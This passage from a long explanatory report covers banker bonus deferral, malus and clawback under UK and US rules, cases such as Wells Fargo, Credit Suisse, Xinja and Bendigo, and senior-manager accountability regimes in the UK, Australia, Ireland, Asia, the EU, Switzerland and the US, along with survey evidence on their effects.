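| March 2027 | £932,000 | £1,068,000 | £1,200,000 |
| March 2028 | £1,199,000 | £801,000 | £1,200,000 |
| March 2029 | £1,466,000 | £534,000 | £1,200,000 |
| March 2030 | £1,733,000 | £267,000 | £960,000 |
| March 2031 | £2,000,000 | none | £720,000 |
| March 2034 | £2,000,000 | none | none |

In September 2030, halfway through the fourth year, the bank's auditors discover that in 2026 her team lent far more to property developers than the bank's limits allowed. The PRA expects the bank to freeze her unpaid awards while it investigates, so the bank does not pay the March 2031 instalment.

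If the bank finds her responsible, it can cancel that last £267,000. Under the rules, a bank should cut unpaid bonuses if there is reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error, if risk management has failed badly, or if the results of the bank or the business unit have fallen sharply.

The other £1,733,000 is already hers, and the bank can get it back only through clawback, which is available for seven years after the award, until March 2034. The bank can extend this period to ten years for senior managers if an investigation has begun. Poor results alone do not justify clawback, but after misbehaviour, material error or a serious failure of risk management, the bank must make "all reasonable efforts" to recover an appropriate amount. It must consider how close she was to the failure and how much responsibility she had.

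The PRA lets the bank cut unpaid awards from other years as well as the 2026 bonus. If she received £2 million every March from 2027 to 2030, the bank would be holding £2.67 million by September 2030. The bank should also look at the people above her. Since October 2025, banks have had to set criteria for cutting the pay of anyone who can reasonably be held responsible for a failure because of their role or seniority. A bank that has kept its statements of responsibilities up to date should be able to identify those people quickly.

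Bankers have several ways to escape these rules, and regulators have tried to block them. Employees must promise not to buy insurance against losing a bonus or place trades that would offset the loss. Bankers can also change jobs, because a new employer often replaces the deferred bonus a recruit gives up by leaving, an arrangement called a buy-out. The replacement must now stay at risk for as long as the original would have. If the old bank later decides that it would have cut the bonus, it tells the new bank, which has to cut the replacement or try to recover it.

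### The rules before October 2025

The UK began to require clawback clauses in bankers' contracts after the PRA's *Clawback* (2014), and soon tightened the rules. For performance years from January 2016, clawback lasted seven years for all important risk-takers and up to ten where proceedings were under way (CMS Law-Now, 2015). The best-paid senior managers also had to wait seven years to receive a bonus in full. They received none of the deferred part until the third year, and the bank had to defer 60% of any bonus of £500,000 or more (PRA Rulebook's *Remuneration Structures*).

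Deferral periods became much shorter in October 2025, but clawback periods did not change. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) describes the change as a cut from eight years to four. The eight years include the period of up to a year for which senior managers had to hold their shares after receiving them. They can now sell deferred shares as soon as they receive them.

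In the example, the amount that the bank could cancel in September 2030 falls from £960,000 to £267,000. If she received the same bonus every year, the total would fall from £4.56 million to £2.67 million.

The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) justifies four years with an analysis of how long banks take to discover bad decisions. In recent years, banks discovered 70% of adverse outcomes within four years, but fewer than half within three. The PRA also wanted to bring Britain's rules closer to those of other countries and make it easier for banks to recruit.

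The 70% figure is only partly reassuring, because the amount of deferred pay a bank still holds now shrinks every year. More than a fifth of the bad outcomes came to light in the fourth year, when the bank would be holding only 13% of the original £2 million. The other 30% emerged after it had paid out everything. The regulators reply that banks can freeze payments, cut later bonuses, use clawback and choose longer deferral than the minimum. The first two work well for someone still at the bank, but less well for someone who left three years earlier.

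Banks may also apply the new timetable to bonuses they awarded under the old one but have not yet paid. A banker whose 2023 bonus was due in stages until 2031 could therefore get it sooner. Earlier payment may help a bank keep staff, but it cannot improve decisions they made in 2023.

### Repayment rules in the United States

The first American rule came from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also made executives certify their company's accounts. Under section 304, if misconduct leads a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must repay any bonus or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the false accounts came out. They must also repay any profit they made from selling the company's shares in those months. Only the SEC can enforce the rule. Executives can owe this money even if they took no part in the misconduct. Maynard Jenkins, the former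 head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed in 2011 to repay $2.8 million, although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud.

Under Rule 10D-1, which the SEC adopted in October 2022, companies must be able to recover pay even when there was no misconduct. The rule requires stock exchanges to make every listed company adopt a recovery policy, according to the SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*. The policy has to cover all current and former executive officers and any pay that depended on financial results in the three financial years before a correction to the company's accounts.

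Suppose a bank pays its finance chief 1% of annual profit above $500 million. It reports a profit of $700 million and pays her $2 million. Two years later it finds that a computer error had counted $80 million of fees too early, so the true profit was $620 million:

| | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | $700m | $620m |
| Profit above $500m | $200m | $120m |
| Bonus at 1% | $2.0m | $1.2m |

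The bank has to recover the $800,000 difference, even if she had nothing to do with the error. The calculation ignores tax, so if she paid 40% on the extra bonus, she kept only $480,000 but has to repay the full $800,000. According to Cooley PubCo (2022), the SEC reasoned that Congress wanted companies to get back money they had paid by mistake, whoever caused the mistake, which would make the rule more a correction than a punishment.

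The rule also covers smaller corrections, which accountants call "little r" restatements. If it didn't, managers would have a reason to describe a serious error as a minor one, according to an SEC staff memo quoted by Mondaq.

British and American clawback therefore suit different problems. In the UK, many kinds of failure can lead to clawback, but the bank has to judge who was responsible. In the US, only a correction to the accounts can trigger it, and the bank then has little choice but to take the money back. The National Law Review noted this contrast when both sets of rules were still proposals. If the head of lending in the earlier example worked for an American bank that had valued her loans honestly, Rule 10D-1 would not require the bank to take back her bonus, however much it lost.

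Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled American financial regulation, required six agencies to write joint rules on pay that encourages bad risks. The rules were due by April 21, 2011 and would cover financial institutions with at least $1 billion of assets. The agencies published proposals in 2011 and 2016 but finished neither. The 2016 version would have required the largest institutions to defer 60% of top executives' annual bonuses for four years.

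Three of the agencies proposed the rule again in May 2024 and expected a fourth to follow, according to *Agencies Issue Proposal on Incentive-Based Compensation*, from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join, and the proposal could not advance without all six agencies. The ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that Travis Hill, then the FDIC's vice chairman, opposed the proposal and called the decision to go ahead "extremely odd".

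The rule was no closer to completion in 2026. The SEC had moved it to its long-term agenda the year before (The Advisors' Blog's *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025)). In *Bank Regulation* (2025), Congress's audit office, the GAO, had urged all six agencies to finish the rule, and all six had agreed. The GAO now records that the Federal Reserve had nothing to report in March 2026, and that the SEC considers its own part closed because it cannot act alone. The housing finance regulator says it is ready to resume when the others are. Each agency can truthfully say that the decision depends on the others, much as bankers used committees as an excuse.

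Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, three large American banks, failed in 2023 while the rule was still unfinished. Their failures cost an estimated $38.7 billion. Between January 2021 and March 2023, their top executives received shares worth about $130 million and disposed of shares worth about $214 million. One of the banks paid bonuses on the day it failed. American Banker's *GAO* describes growing support in Congress at the time for tougher rules on the executives of failed banks.

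These figures support clawback more than deferral. The GAO found that the three banks paid their executives much as similar banks that survived did. Performance-based pay made up a median of 86% of total pay at the failed banks and 83% at the others, and most long-term awards already took three or four years to pay out. Deferring pay for that long evidently did not prevent the failures, and the structure of executives' pay does not explain why these three banks failed and the others did not.

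### Wells Fargo and Credit Suisse

The best-known case of a bank taking back its executives' pay is Wells Fargo, where staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened perhaps millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016, after a public outcry, the board cancelled about $41 million of unpaid shares belonging to the chief executive, John Stumpf, and about $19 million belonging to Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch network. After an investigation by its independent directors, the board went further in April 2017:

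| | Unpaid shares cancelled, 2016 | Share options cancelled, 2017 | Paid money recovered, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf | $41m | none | $28m |
| Carrie Tolstedt | $19m | $47m | none |

These sums are far larger than any fine under the UK regime, and the board imposed the first within weeks of the scandal breaking. But only $28 million of the $135 million, about a fifth, was money an executive had already received. The rest was shares and options that the bank could cancel without asking anyone to return money.

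Wells Fargo did not have to correct its accounts over the scandal, so neither section 304 nor a rule like 10D-1 would have required any of this. The board used its own powers, after politicians and customers had become furious. A board under less pressure might have done nothing, particularly if its members had approved the sales strategy.

Governments have had more trouble when they cancel bonuses themselves. Credit Suisse nearly collapsed in March 2023, and its rival UBS took it over with support from the Swiss state. The Swiss finance ministry then ordered Credit Suisse to cancel all outstanding bonuses for its executive board, half for the next level down and a quarter for the level below that. The order covered about 1,000 people and CHF 50–60 million. Former managers challenged it in court, and in 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled in their favour.

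Some of those managers had probably contributed little to the bank's troubles, since the order set the cuts by rank rather than conduct. Cancelling bonuses by government order after a rescue is also riskier than cancelling them under a contract that allowed for it from the start. The British rules reduce that risk by requiring banks to put malus and clawback into employment contracts and to let a banker under investigation reply before the bank decides.

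### Why banks cancel more than they recover

Malus (cancelling a deferred bonus before it is paid) and clawback (recovering a bonus already paid) differ mainly in who has to sue. With malus, the bank still has the money, so a banker who thinks the decision was unfair has to take the bank to court. With clawback, if the banker refuses to repay the bonus, the bank has to go to court and prove its case.

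That case may be as hard to prove as a regulator's, because the bank's own documents may show that other executives approved the loans. A trial would make those documents public, perhaps while customers and shareholders are suing the bank over the same events. The executives who would decide whether to sue may also be named in them.

A bank can usually recover pay only if the banker agreed to this beforehand, so it generally can't recover awards that predate a clawback clause. Local employment law may also limit the clause, and recovery may be harder if the banker has moved abroad.

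Tax makes recovery harder on the banker. In the example of the £2 million bonus, the bank had paid £1,733,000 by the time it discovered the failure. If the banker paid 47% of that in income tax and national insurance, she kept about £918,000. To repay the full sum, she would have to find about £815,000 more than she received after tax, and she may already have spent the money on a house. British taxpayers may be able to get tax relief on pay they have to return, but it is worth less to someone who has since retired and has little income to set it against.

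Regulators do not expect banks to recover every pound. British banks need only make reasonable efforts to recover an appropriate amount, and Rule 10D-1 lets a company give up if pursuing the money would cost more than it would bring in. Suing a former executive for £100,000 would be expensive, and a bank might reasonably prefer to settle.

This is the best argument for long deferral, and it makes the October 2025 changes harder to justify. Britain kept a clawback period of seven to ten years, but reduced the amount that banks can withhold without resorting to clawback. Cancelled pay can reduce a later fine from the regulator, as it did for Jes Staley of Barclays.

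### Whether bankers' pay caused the risks

The case for withholding bonuses assumes that bankers took bad risks because they could collect their pay before the losses appeared. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann tested this by studying Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers in *The Wages of Failure* (2010). Many people believed that the two firms' top executives had lost their fortunes along with the shareholders, which would mean the executives had not knowingly gambled.

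Bebchuk and colleagues used company filings to add up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman received from cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. The total was about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman, much more than the value of the shares the executives had owned in 2000. The executives never had to return the bonuses, and they came out well ahead despite losing what they still held in shares at the end.

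René Stulz and Rüdiger Fahlenbrach reached a different conclusion in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), which looked at almost 100 American banks. Banks whose chief executives had more to lose alongside their shareholders did no better in the crisis, and there was some evidence that they did worse. If pay had caused the crisis, those banks should have done better. Chief executives had not sold their shares in advance, and they lost about $30 million on average.

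Both findings can be true, because an executive can take hundreds of millions of dollars out of a bank over eight years and still lose a great deal on the remaining shares. The first study shows that the executives could profit from short-term gains, but not that this was why they took the risks. The second suggests that most chief executives did not see the crash coming. It also casts doubt on whether paying bankers in shares makes banks safer, since shareholders may gain from risks whose losses fall partly on taxpayers.

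Other research gives some support to longer waits. Kolasinski and Yang found that American financial firms whose chief executives could sell their shares and options sooner had more exposure to subprime mortgages and were more likely to get into trouble (cited in De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026, *Deregulating Banker Pay*). But Erel and colleagues found no link between chief executives' incentives and how many highly rated mortgage securities their banks held.

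The closest test of the British deferral rules is Kleymenova and Tuna's study of the 2010 code, which required banks to defer some bonus pay for at least three years. After the code was introduced, UK banks' contribution to risk in the financial system fell relative to that of other British companies. Kleymenova and Tuna found no such drop relative to European or American banks, which were facing new rules of their own.

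There is also evidence that clawback leads executives to replace one kind of misconduct with another. Many American companies adopted clawback policies before they had to. Ed deHaan, Frank Hodge and Terry Shevlin (2013) found that financial reporting improved at these companies compared with similar ones that had not adopted clawback. Lilian Chan and colleagues (2015) found that the adopters manipulated their accounts less but more often raised profits by changing how they ran the business, such as by cutting research. Their profits rose at first and fell back later. Researchers found the same shift after executives were required to certify accounts. Companies that volunteer for clawback may differ from others in many ways, but the result makes sense because the usual American policy applies to false figures and not to bad decisions.

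### What happened when Britain removed its bonus cap

The EU took the blunter approach of capping bankers' bonuses. From 2014, a bonus could be no larger than the banker's fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders agreed. Britain kept the cap after leaving the EU, until October 31, 2023. EU banks are still subject to it, so De Angelis and colleagues could compare them with British banks.

The researchers measured how pay and risk changed at UK banks and subtracted the change at EU banks over the same period. If pay rose by 25% in Britain and 6% in the EU, for example, they would attribute about 19 percentage points of the rise to the end of the bonus cap. They collected the pay figures by hand from banks' annual disclosures. The 2025 version of the study used pay data from eight UK and 34 EU banks, and measured the cost of insuring against default by 16 UK and 48 EU banks.

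Total pay per person for top managers rose by about 18.7% at UK banks relative to EU banks. Bonuses and other variable pay rose by 32.1%, while fixed pay fell by 15.4%. Despite the bigger bonuses, the cost of insuring against a default did not rise significantly, although there was weak evidence of an increase from early 2025. The risk of extreme falls in UK banks' share prices did not change either.

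But UK banks' betas, which measure how sensitive their shares are to the wider market, rose by between 0.2 and 0.3 relative to those of EU banks. If a share's beta rises from 1 to 1.3, it tends to fall by 13% instead of 10% when the market falls by 10%. UK banks also borrowed more relative to their capital. De Angelis and colleagues think larger bonuses encourage managers to take this kind of risk because managers can offset it with their own investments.

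The timing makes that explanation doubtful. Much of the increase in beta came after September 2022, when the government first announced it would remove the cap, but banks could not change pay until more than a year later. The announcement was also part of a tax-cutting budget that caused turmoil in British markets. In addition, only six of the UK banks in the 2025 version had listed shares. The results for pay are more convincing because they cover the period after the cap ended.

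Removing the cap did not raise the value of UK banks, although the cap's opponents had said that removing it would help the banks attract better people. De Angelis and colleagues suggest that banks competed harder for the same bankers and drove up everyone's pay. The cap may have saved banks money by preventing this. The UK banks that had relied most on bonuses in 2013 went back to them most strongly after almost ten years under the cap.

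### Higher salaries instead of bonuses

A common objection to all these rules is that banks will raise salaries to make up for smaller or riskier bonuses, and nobody can claw back a salary. Under the cap, many banks did move pay into fixed allowances, and one senior dealmaker told a journalist that "fixed allowances have been good to us".

Suppose a banker earns £1 million in salary and a £2 million bonus. The bank has to defer at least £1,068,000 and can try to recover the whole bonus. If a cap leads the bank to pay £1.5 million of each instead, it has to defer only £768,000, and another £500,000 can never be clawed back. The higher salary is also a fixed cost that the bank can't easily cut in a bad year. Top managers' fixed pay fell after Britain removed the cap, which suggests that this cost was real, although their total pay rose a lot.

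The objection is less convincing against deferral and clawback, which do not limit the size of a bonus. Bankers may still want more money in return for waiting, and the regulators hope that shorter deferral will persuade banks to pay less in salary and more in bonuses. That would put more pay at risk, but for less time, so the net effect depends on how much pay banks move from salaries to bonuses. Pushing salaries as low as possible would be unwise, because a board will find it hard to cancel a bonus that its executives need to live on. The British rules therefore require fixed pay to be high enough for a bank to pay no bonus.

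## How other countries designed their regimes

Several countries have adopted parts of Britain's approach since 2016, though few have copied all of it. Some adopted the responsibility maps without the fines. The United States has no maps, and instead bans and fines individuals after something has gone wrong. The table compares the rules now in force.

| Place | Who is covered | Does a regulator approve them first? | Can they be fined? | Must banks defer bonuses? |
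|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Senior managers at almost all financial firms | Yes | Yes | Yes, at large banks |
| Australia | All directors and the top executives of banks, insurers and pension funds | No, firms only register them | Only for helping the firm break the rules | Yes |
| Ireland | Directors and top managers of banks, insurers and some investment firms | Yes | Yes | Yes, under EU rules |
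| Hong Kong | Managers in charge of core functions at securities firms | Some of them | Yes | Not under this scheme |
| Singapore | Senior managers at most financial firms | Some, under other laws | Not for ignoring the guidelines | No fixed share |
| South Korea | Executives of financial firms | No | Suspension or removal is more usual | Yes |
| EU | Directors, senior managers and heads of key functions at banks | Depends on the country | Yes | Yes |
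| United States | Directors, employees and others involved in running a bank | Usually not | Yes | No general rule |

The burden of proof varies less. British, Irish and American regulators have to show that the person fell short. The Australian regulator can ban someone without going to court, but the person can ask for a review. In South Korea, regulators may reduce or waive a sanction if the executive took considerable care, which gives executives a strong reason to keep records.

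### Australia's two regimes

Australia began with the Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR), which applied to large banks from July 2018 and to smaller ones a year later. The Financial Accountability Regime (FAR) replaced it for banks on March 15, 2024, and was extended to insurers and pension funds a year later, according to the disqualification register of the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA (2026)). APRA, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, runs the FAR jointly with the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates conduct. The regime covers about 4,500 people (ASIC (2026)).

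These "accountable persons" include every member of the board, whereas most ordinary non-executive directors in Britain are not senior managers. The proposed list of executives also went beyond the usual posts to include the head of human resources (Zhou 2022, *Bills Digest No. 18, 2022–23*, a briefing for the Australian Parliament).

An accountable person must act with honesty, integrity and due care, be open with the regulators, and take reasonable steps to protect the firm's financial soundness. The FAR added a fourth duty, to take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of a long list of financial laws. The Law Council of Australia called this duty the most onerous part of the new regime and thought it might encourage box-ticking.

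Firms must register their accountable persons, but the regulators do not vet each candidate as British regulators do. This is quicker and cheaper, and it relies more on removing unsuitable people later.

Australian firms must defer at least 40% of an accountable person's bonus for at least four years, unless the bonus is under A$50,000. If the person fails to meet their duties, the firm must cut the bonus in proportion to the failure. On a bonus of A$2 million, an Australian bank would withhold A$800,000 for the full four years. A British bank must withhold a larger share of a £2 million bonus at first, but can release it in yearly instalments, so it may hold only £267,000 in the final year. The Australian rule therefore leaves more of the bonus available to cut when problems take three or four years to emerge.

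### The argument over fining executives

Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR) allowed the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) to disqualify individuals but not to seek fines against them. Banks could face penalties of up to A$222 million, depending on their size (Clifford Chance's *Financial Accountability Regime Bill 2021 (Cth)* (2022)). In January 2020 the Australian Treasury proposed that BEAR's replacement, the Financial Accountability Regime, should let courts fine executives too. The bill the government introduced in October 2021 left out those fines.

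The Australian Banking Association had lobbied for several years against fines for individual executives. It argued that losing a bonus and being barred from the industry were already serious penalties, and that there was no evidence they were ineffective. Seven consumer groups replied that without fines the law was unlikely to hold executives to account. One of them, CHOICE, pointed out that the Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR) had not led to a single fine, disqualification or cancelled bonus in three years.

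The fines nearly came back in November 2022. The Labor government needed the Greens' votes to speed a group of bills through the Senate, and the Greens wanted fines of up to A$1.1 million in return. The head of the banking association asked for an urgent call with the minister, who then withdrew the bill, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Financial sector revolts on FAR changes* (2022). A Greens senator accused the minister of breaking a handshake agreement. Some banks feared that fines would make it harder to hire executives and would make their existing ones too cautious. The banks could also point out that the royal commission behind the bill had not recommended individual fines.

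Parliament passed the law in 2023 with a narrower penalty. A court can fine people who help a firm break the rules or are knowingly involved in the breach. The bill set the maximum fine at the greater of A$1.375 million or three times the benefit from the breach (Zhou, 2023, in *Financial Accountability Regime Bill 2023*). An executive who was merely careless can lose a bonus or be banned, but cannot be fined.

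The banks were right that a ban can be a heavier penalty than a fine. An executive who earns A$900,000 a year and could earn A$500,000 outside banking would lose A$2.4 million from a six-year ban, more than twice the fine the Greens wanted. But a director about to retire would lose almost nothing from a ban, so only a fine would have been a real threat. The fine for helping a firm break the rules remains untested, because regulators had brought no civil penalty cases under either regime before August 2026.

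### Westpac and Xinja

The first big test of BEAR involved Westpac, one of Australia's four largest banks, which paid a A$1.3 billion penalty for 23 million breaches of money-laundering law. APRA investigated whether the bank had also broken BEAR, but closed the case in March 2021 without finding evidence of a breach (APRA (2021)). Coburn complained in *Westpac executives escape AML liability* that nobody at the bank had been held accountable. Part of the reason may be that BEAR did not cover anything Westpac's executives had done before July 2018.

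APRA had more success with Xinja, a small online bank that returned its customers' deposits and gave up its licence in 2021. Between May and August 2020, Xinja raised money from three investors and reported it to APRA as capital of the highest quality, which a bank never has to repay and can use immediately to absorb losses. It did not tell APRA about side agreements with the investors that changed the terms. If a side agreement promises to repay an investor, for example, the money is closer to a loan and will not protect depositors.

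APRA (2025) banned two of Xinja's directors from senior posts in banking. It banned Craig Swanger, a non-executive director, for ten years, partly because he had altered documents that he knew were going to APRA's investigators. It banned Eric Wilson, the chief executive, for eight years. APRA found that Wilson had failed to take due care and had not been open with it, but did not find that he had breached the duty of honesty and integrity.

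In May 2026 APRA (2026) banned Xinja's former chair, Lindley Edwards, for six years, without alleging dishonesty. It said she should have known the money did not qualify as capital and had "inappropriately relied on others". The PRA had made a similar criticism of Carlos Abarca at TSB, but only fined him.

These three bans are good evidence that a regulator can punish non-executive directors, and can punish poor oversight as well as lying. They are weaker evidence about large banks. Xinja was a start-up that had already closed, and the bans concerned a specific set of transactions. APRA imposed the first ban almost four years after opening its investigation. Its May 2026 register lists no other bans under the FAR, and all three were for breaches of the older BEAR duties.

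### A responsibility that belonged to nobody

The other Australian case involves a gap in the documents. Bendigo and Adelaide Bank ran Alliance Bank, a network of five former credit unions with about 38,000 customers and a separate computer system. Bendigo's chief transformation officer was responsible for the bank's technology. In August 2022, during a review of executives' accountability statements, the bank proposed to exclude Alliance Bank's computer operations from his statement.

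According to APRA's *Statement of Agreed Facts and Admissions* (2026), which Bendigo also agreed to, a slide then listed the proposed new owner as "Alliance Bank & CCO, Consumer (TBC)", meaning the chief customer officer, to be confirmed. The executives discussed the drafts at a workshop, and an updated slide carried the comment "roles confirmed". In September the transformation officer signed a statement, effective August 29, that excluded the work. The customer officer's statement of the same date did not include it, and neither did anyone else's for the next year.

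In March 2023 a hacker broke into about 257 Alliance Bank accounts by trying common passwords. When the attack began, 1,598 customers at one of the five credit unions had the password "123456". Bendigo could not recover about A$140,000, and it repaid all the customers who had lost money.

In August 2026 Bendigo admitted that it had failed to assign the responsibility and that its security had been inadequate (APRA, *Bendigo and Adelaide Bank admits to breaching its BEAR obligations*, 2026). The Federal Court approved a penalty of A$8 million that November (Martin, *Bendigo Bank hit with $8m penalty over Alliance Bank cyber breach*, 2026). The penalty was 57 times the unrecovered money, but less than six days of the bank's profit at its 2023–24 rate.

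The gap probably made matters worse, but it cannot have been the only cause, because a security test had identified weak passwords in June 2020, more than two years before anyone rewrote the statements. The lawyers Beaton, Murray and colleagues (2026) report in *APRA v Bendigo and Adelaide Bank* that the test results never reached the head of Alliance Bank, who was supposed to manage the risk and had no background in technology. An unsuccessful attack in October 2022 exploited the same weaknesses. By then nobody's statement covered the system, so no executive was clearly obliged to respond.

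Beaton and colleagues note that this was the first civil penalty case under BEAR or the FAR, and that APRA made no public allegations against any individual. They suggest that outside the worst cases, banks usually deal with individuals themselves, for example by cutting their pay. The result is still awkward for a regime about personal accountability, because if nobody holds a responsibility, a regulator can fine the bank for leaving it unassigned but has no obvious person to pursue for doing the job badly.

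Australia, like Britain, is now reducing the paperwork. In June 2026 ASIC and APRA proposed to drop some reporting, including details of who reports to each accountable person. The government also plans to change the law so that firms provide statements and maps only when asked. The regulators intend to finish their changes by the end of 2026 and put them into effect early in 2027 (APRA). Bendigo's case suggests that collecting the documents is a weak safeguard, because the gap lasted a year even though BEAR required banks to give their statements to APRA. It would have helped if someone had checked that each responsibility removed from one executive's statement appeared in another's.

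### Ireland, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea

Ireland's Senior Executive Accountability Regime is the closest to the British model. The Central Bank of Ireland proposed it in 2018, after lenders had wrongly denied thousands of customers cheap "tracker" mortgages. The regime has applied to executives since July 2024 and to non-executive directors since July 2025. Firms must prepare responsibility statements and maps, and managers must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their areas. The Central Bank can fine an individual up to €1 million. The 2023 Act that created the regime also lets the Central Bank pursue a person for breaking the conduct standards without first proving a case against the firm. The Xinja and Staley cases each took years, so it is too early to judge the Irish regime by its penalties.

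Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission did something similar without a new law. Since 2017 it has required securities firms and fund managers to name a manager in charge of each of eight core functions, such as risk management, compliance and technology. Those who run the whole firm or a main line of business normally also need the commission's approval. The commission could already discipline people involved in managing a licensed firm, with fines of up to HK$10 million or three times the profit from the misconduct, so the scheme mainly made those people easier to identify.

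The Monetary Authority of Singapore chose guidelines, which took effect in September 2021. It asks firms to identify their senior managers, make their responsibilities clear and hold them to account. Ignoring the guidelines is not an offence, but the authority can count it against a firm when assessing the firm's risk. Firms can therefore adapt the system to their size, but individual managers have less to fear from it.

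South Korea changed its law after its regulators lost a court case. They had reprimanded Sohn Tae-seung, the head of Woori Financial Group, over the sale of risky investment funds to ordinary customers. He challenged the reprimand, and the Supreme Court sided with him in December 2022. The law required firms to set up internal controls but did not give regulators a clear basis for punishing an executive when staff failed to follow them. An amended law, in force since July 2024, makes executives responsible for managing the controls in their own areas and gives the chief executive overall responsibility. Banks and financial holding companies had to submit maps of these responsibilities by January 2025, with later deadlines for other firms.

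### Newer rules in the EU and Switzerland

A 2024 EU directive, CRD VI, requires banks to write a statement of the role and duties of each director, senior manager and head of a key function, and to map their reporting lines and responsibilities. Member states had until January 10, 2026 to put this into national law. The directive adopts Britain's document requirements but not its duty of responsibility, so a regulator still needs a basis in other rules to punish a manager for failing to prevent a breach. The maps may help the regulator identify the manager, but the requirement is too new to tell.

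Switzerland has only proposed a regime. In August 2026 the government began consulting on a senior managers regime for banks with at least 250 employees, as part of its response to the near-collapse of Credit Suisse. Each bank would have to document who is responsible for which decisions, so that the bank or the regulator, FINMA, could act against the right person (Swiss Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026)). CMS's *Switzerland's too big to fail regulatory package* (2026) describes the regime as modelled on Britain's.

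The proposal would also let FINMA fine institutions, which it currently cannot do. The most senior or best-paid managers at systemically important banks would face clawback and wait longer for part of their bonuses. The courts ruled against the government's cancellation of Credit Suisse bonuses, which is a good reason to write such powers into law before the next crisis.

The Swiss Bankers Association's *Mammoth project enters next phase* (2026) supports a senior managers regime in principle, provided it is proportionate. The consultation closed on November 19, 2026, and the changes will take effect in 2029 at the earliest (FStech's *Switzerland pressing ahead with too-big-to-fail banking regulations*), six years after Credit Suisse was rescued.

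### American bans and fines

American banking agencies do not require a map of responsibilities. They rely on section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which lets them remove people from a bank and prohibit them from working at any other insured bank. To impose a prohibition order, an agency generally has to prove three things:

1. The person broke a law or an order, engaged in an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached a duty to the bank.
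2. The bank lost money or probably would, its depositors' interests suffered or could have, or the person gained from the conduct.
3. The person was dishonest, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

Suppose a head of lending exceeds the bank's limits for two years despite repeated warnings, and the bank loses $50 million. The lending was unsafe, the bank lost money, and the ignored warnings are evidence of continuing disregard. If she had instead made one large loan after an honest but poor assessment, the agency would probably fail to prove continuing disregard. It could still seek a civil penalty, which does not always require such serious fault. Penalties rise with the seriousness of the conduct and can build up for each day it continues.

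Agencies have used these powers against senior executives at Wells Fargo, one of the country's largest banks. In January 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced that John Stumpf, the bank's former chief executive, had agreed to a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million penalty over its sales scandal. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, accepted a ban and a $17 million penalty in 2023. Both penalties were far larger than Jes Staley's £1.1 million fine in Britain, and came on top of pay that Wells Fargo had already taken back.

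The American system can be severe without assigning responsibilities in advance, but it is less suited to punishing ordinary carelessness. An American agency could not have banned Lindley Edwards merely because she should have known that Xinja's capital was not genuine. It would have had to prove that she was dishonest or had shown wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

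## Whether personal accountability changes what managers do

Regulators impose few bans and fines, usually years after the damage, so personal accountability rules are worth having mainly if they lead managers to make better decisions beforehand. Because outsiders rarely see those decisions, most researchers have asked bankers whether the rules changed how they work, and most have said yes.

### Who asked, and whom

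The largest survey is in the PRA's 2020 evaluation of the UK regime. The PRA invited 140 banks and insurers to take part, and 120 replied. It asked the senior manager who oversaw the regime at each firm whether the regime had meaningfully improved behaviour in the industry. Of the 117 who answered, 94% said it had.

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed senior managers in 2019 and reported "a meaningful and tangible change in culture, behaviour and attitudes towards risk", according to the law firm Rahman Ravelli. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* (2019) and *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (Hickman and Brener, 2025) both relied on interviews. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023) combined interviews with a survey to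 study BEAR, Australia's first accountability regime.

| Study | Who ran it | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| PRA, 2020 | The regulator | 120 banks and insurers |
| FCA, 2019 | The regulator | 45 people at 15 banks and similar firms |
| UK Finance, 2019 | The banks' trade association | 60 senior managers at 25 institutions |
| Hickman and Brener, 2025 | Academic lawyers | People who had implemented the UK regime or were subject to it |
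| Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023 | Business school academics | 41 interviewees at 15 organisations, plus a survey |

### What bankers say has changed

The clearest reported changes are in everyday management. In the PRA's survey, 94% of firms said handovers between managers had improved, and 79% said the board's responsibilities were clearer. The FCA heard that banks had tightened their approval of new products. *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021) reports that executives in Australia consulted risk and compliance staff more often, and that people made decisions and fixed problems instead of leaving them.

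The Australian interviewees also described less groupthink in committees, because members knew that individuals would have to answer for the committee's decisions. Davies (2025), in *Beyond Accountability?*, calls assigning individual accountability for collective decisions "a bogus exercise which few take seriously". These bankers evidently did take it seriously, which counts against the second half of that claim.

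Answers were less positive when the questions were more specific. While 94% of senior managers saw an improvement in the industry, 83% saw one in their own work and that of their immediate colleagues. Many of the firms the FCA visited could not explain what breaking a conduct rule would look like in their business, and most could not show that their assessments of certified staff worked. UK Finance found less evidence of change among staff below the top managers.

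The improvement may also fade. Hickman and Brener's interviewees thought that firms had gone into "over-drive" in 2016 and that regulators' attention had since moved elsewhere. Canestrari-Soh feared that BEAR's effect would weaken as bankers forgot the scandals that led to it.

### How far to trust the answers

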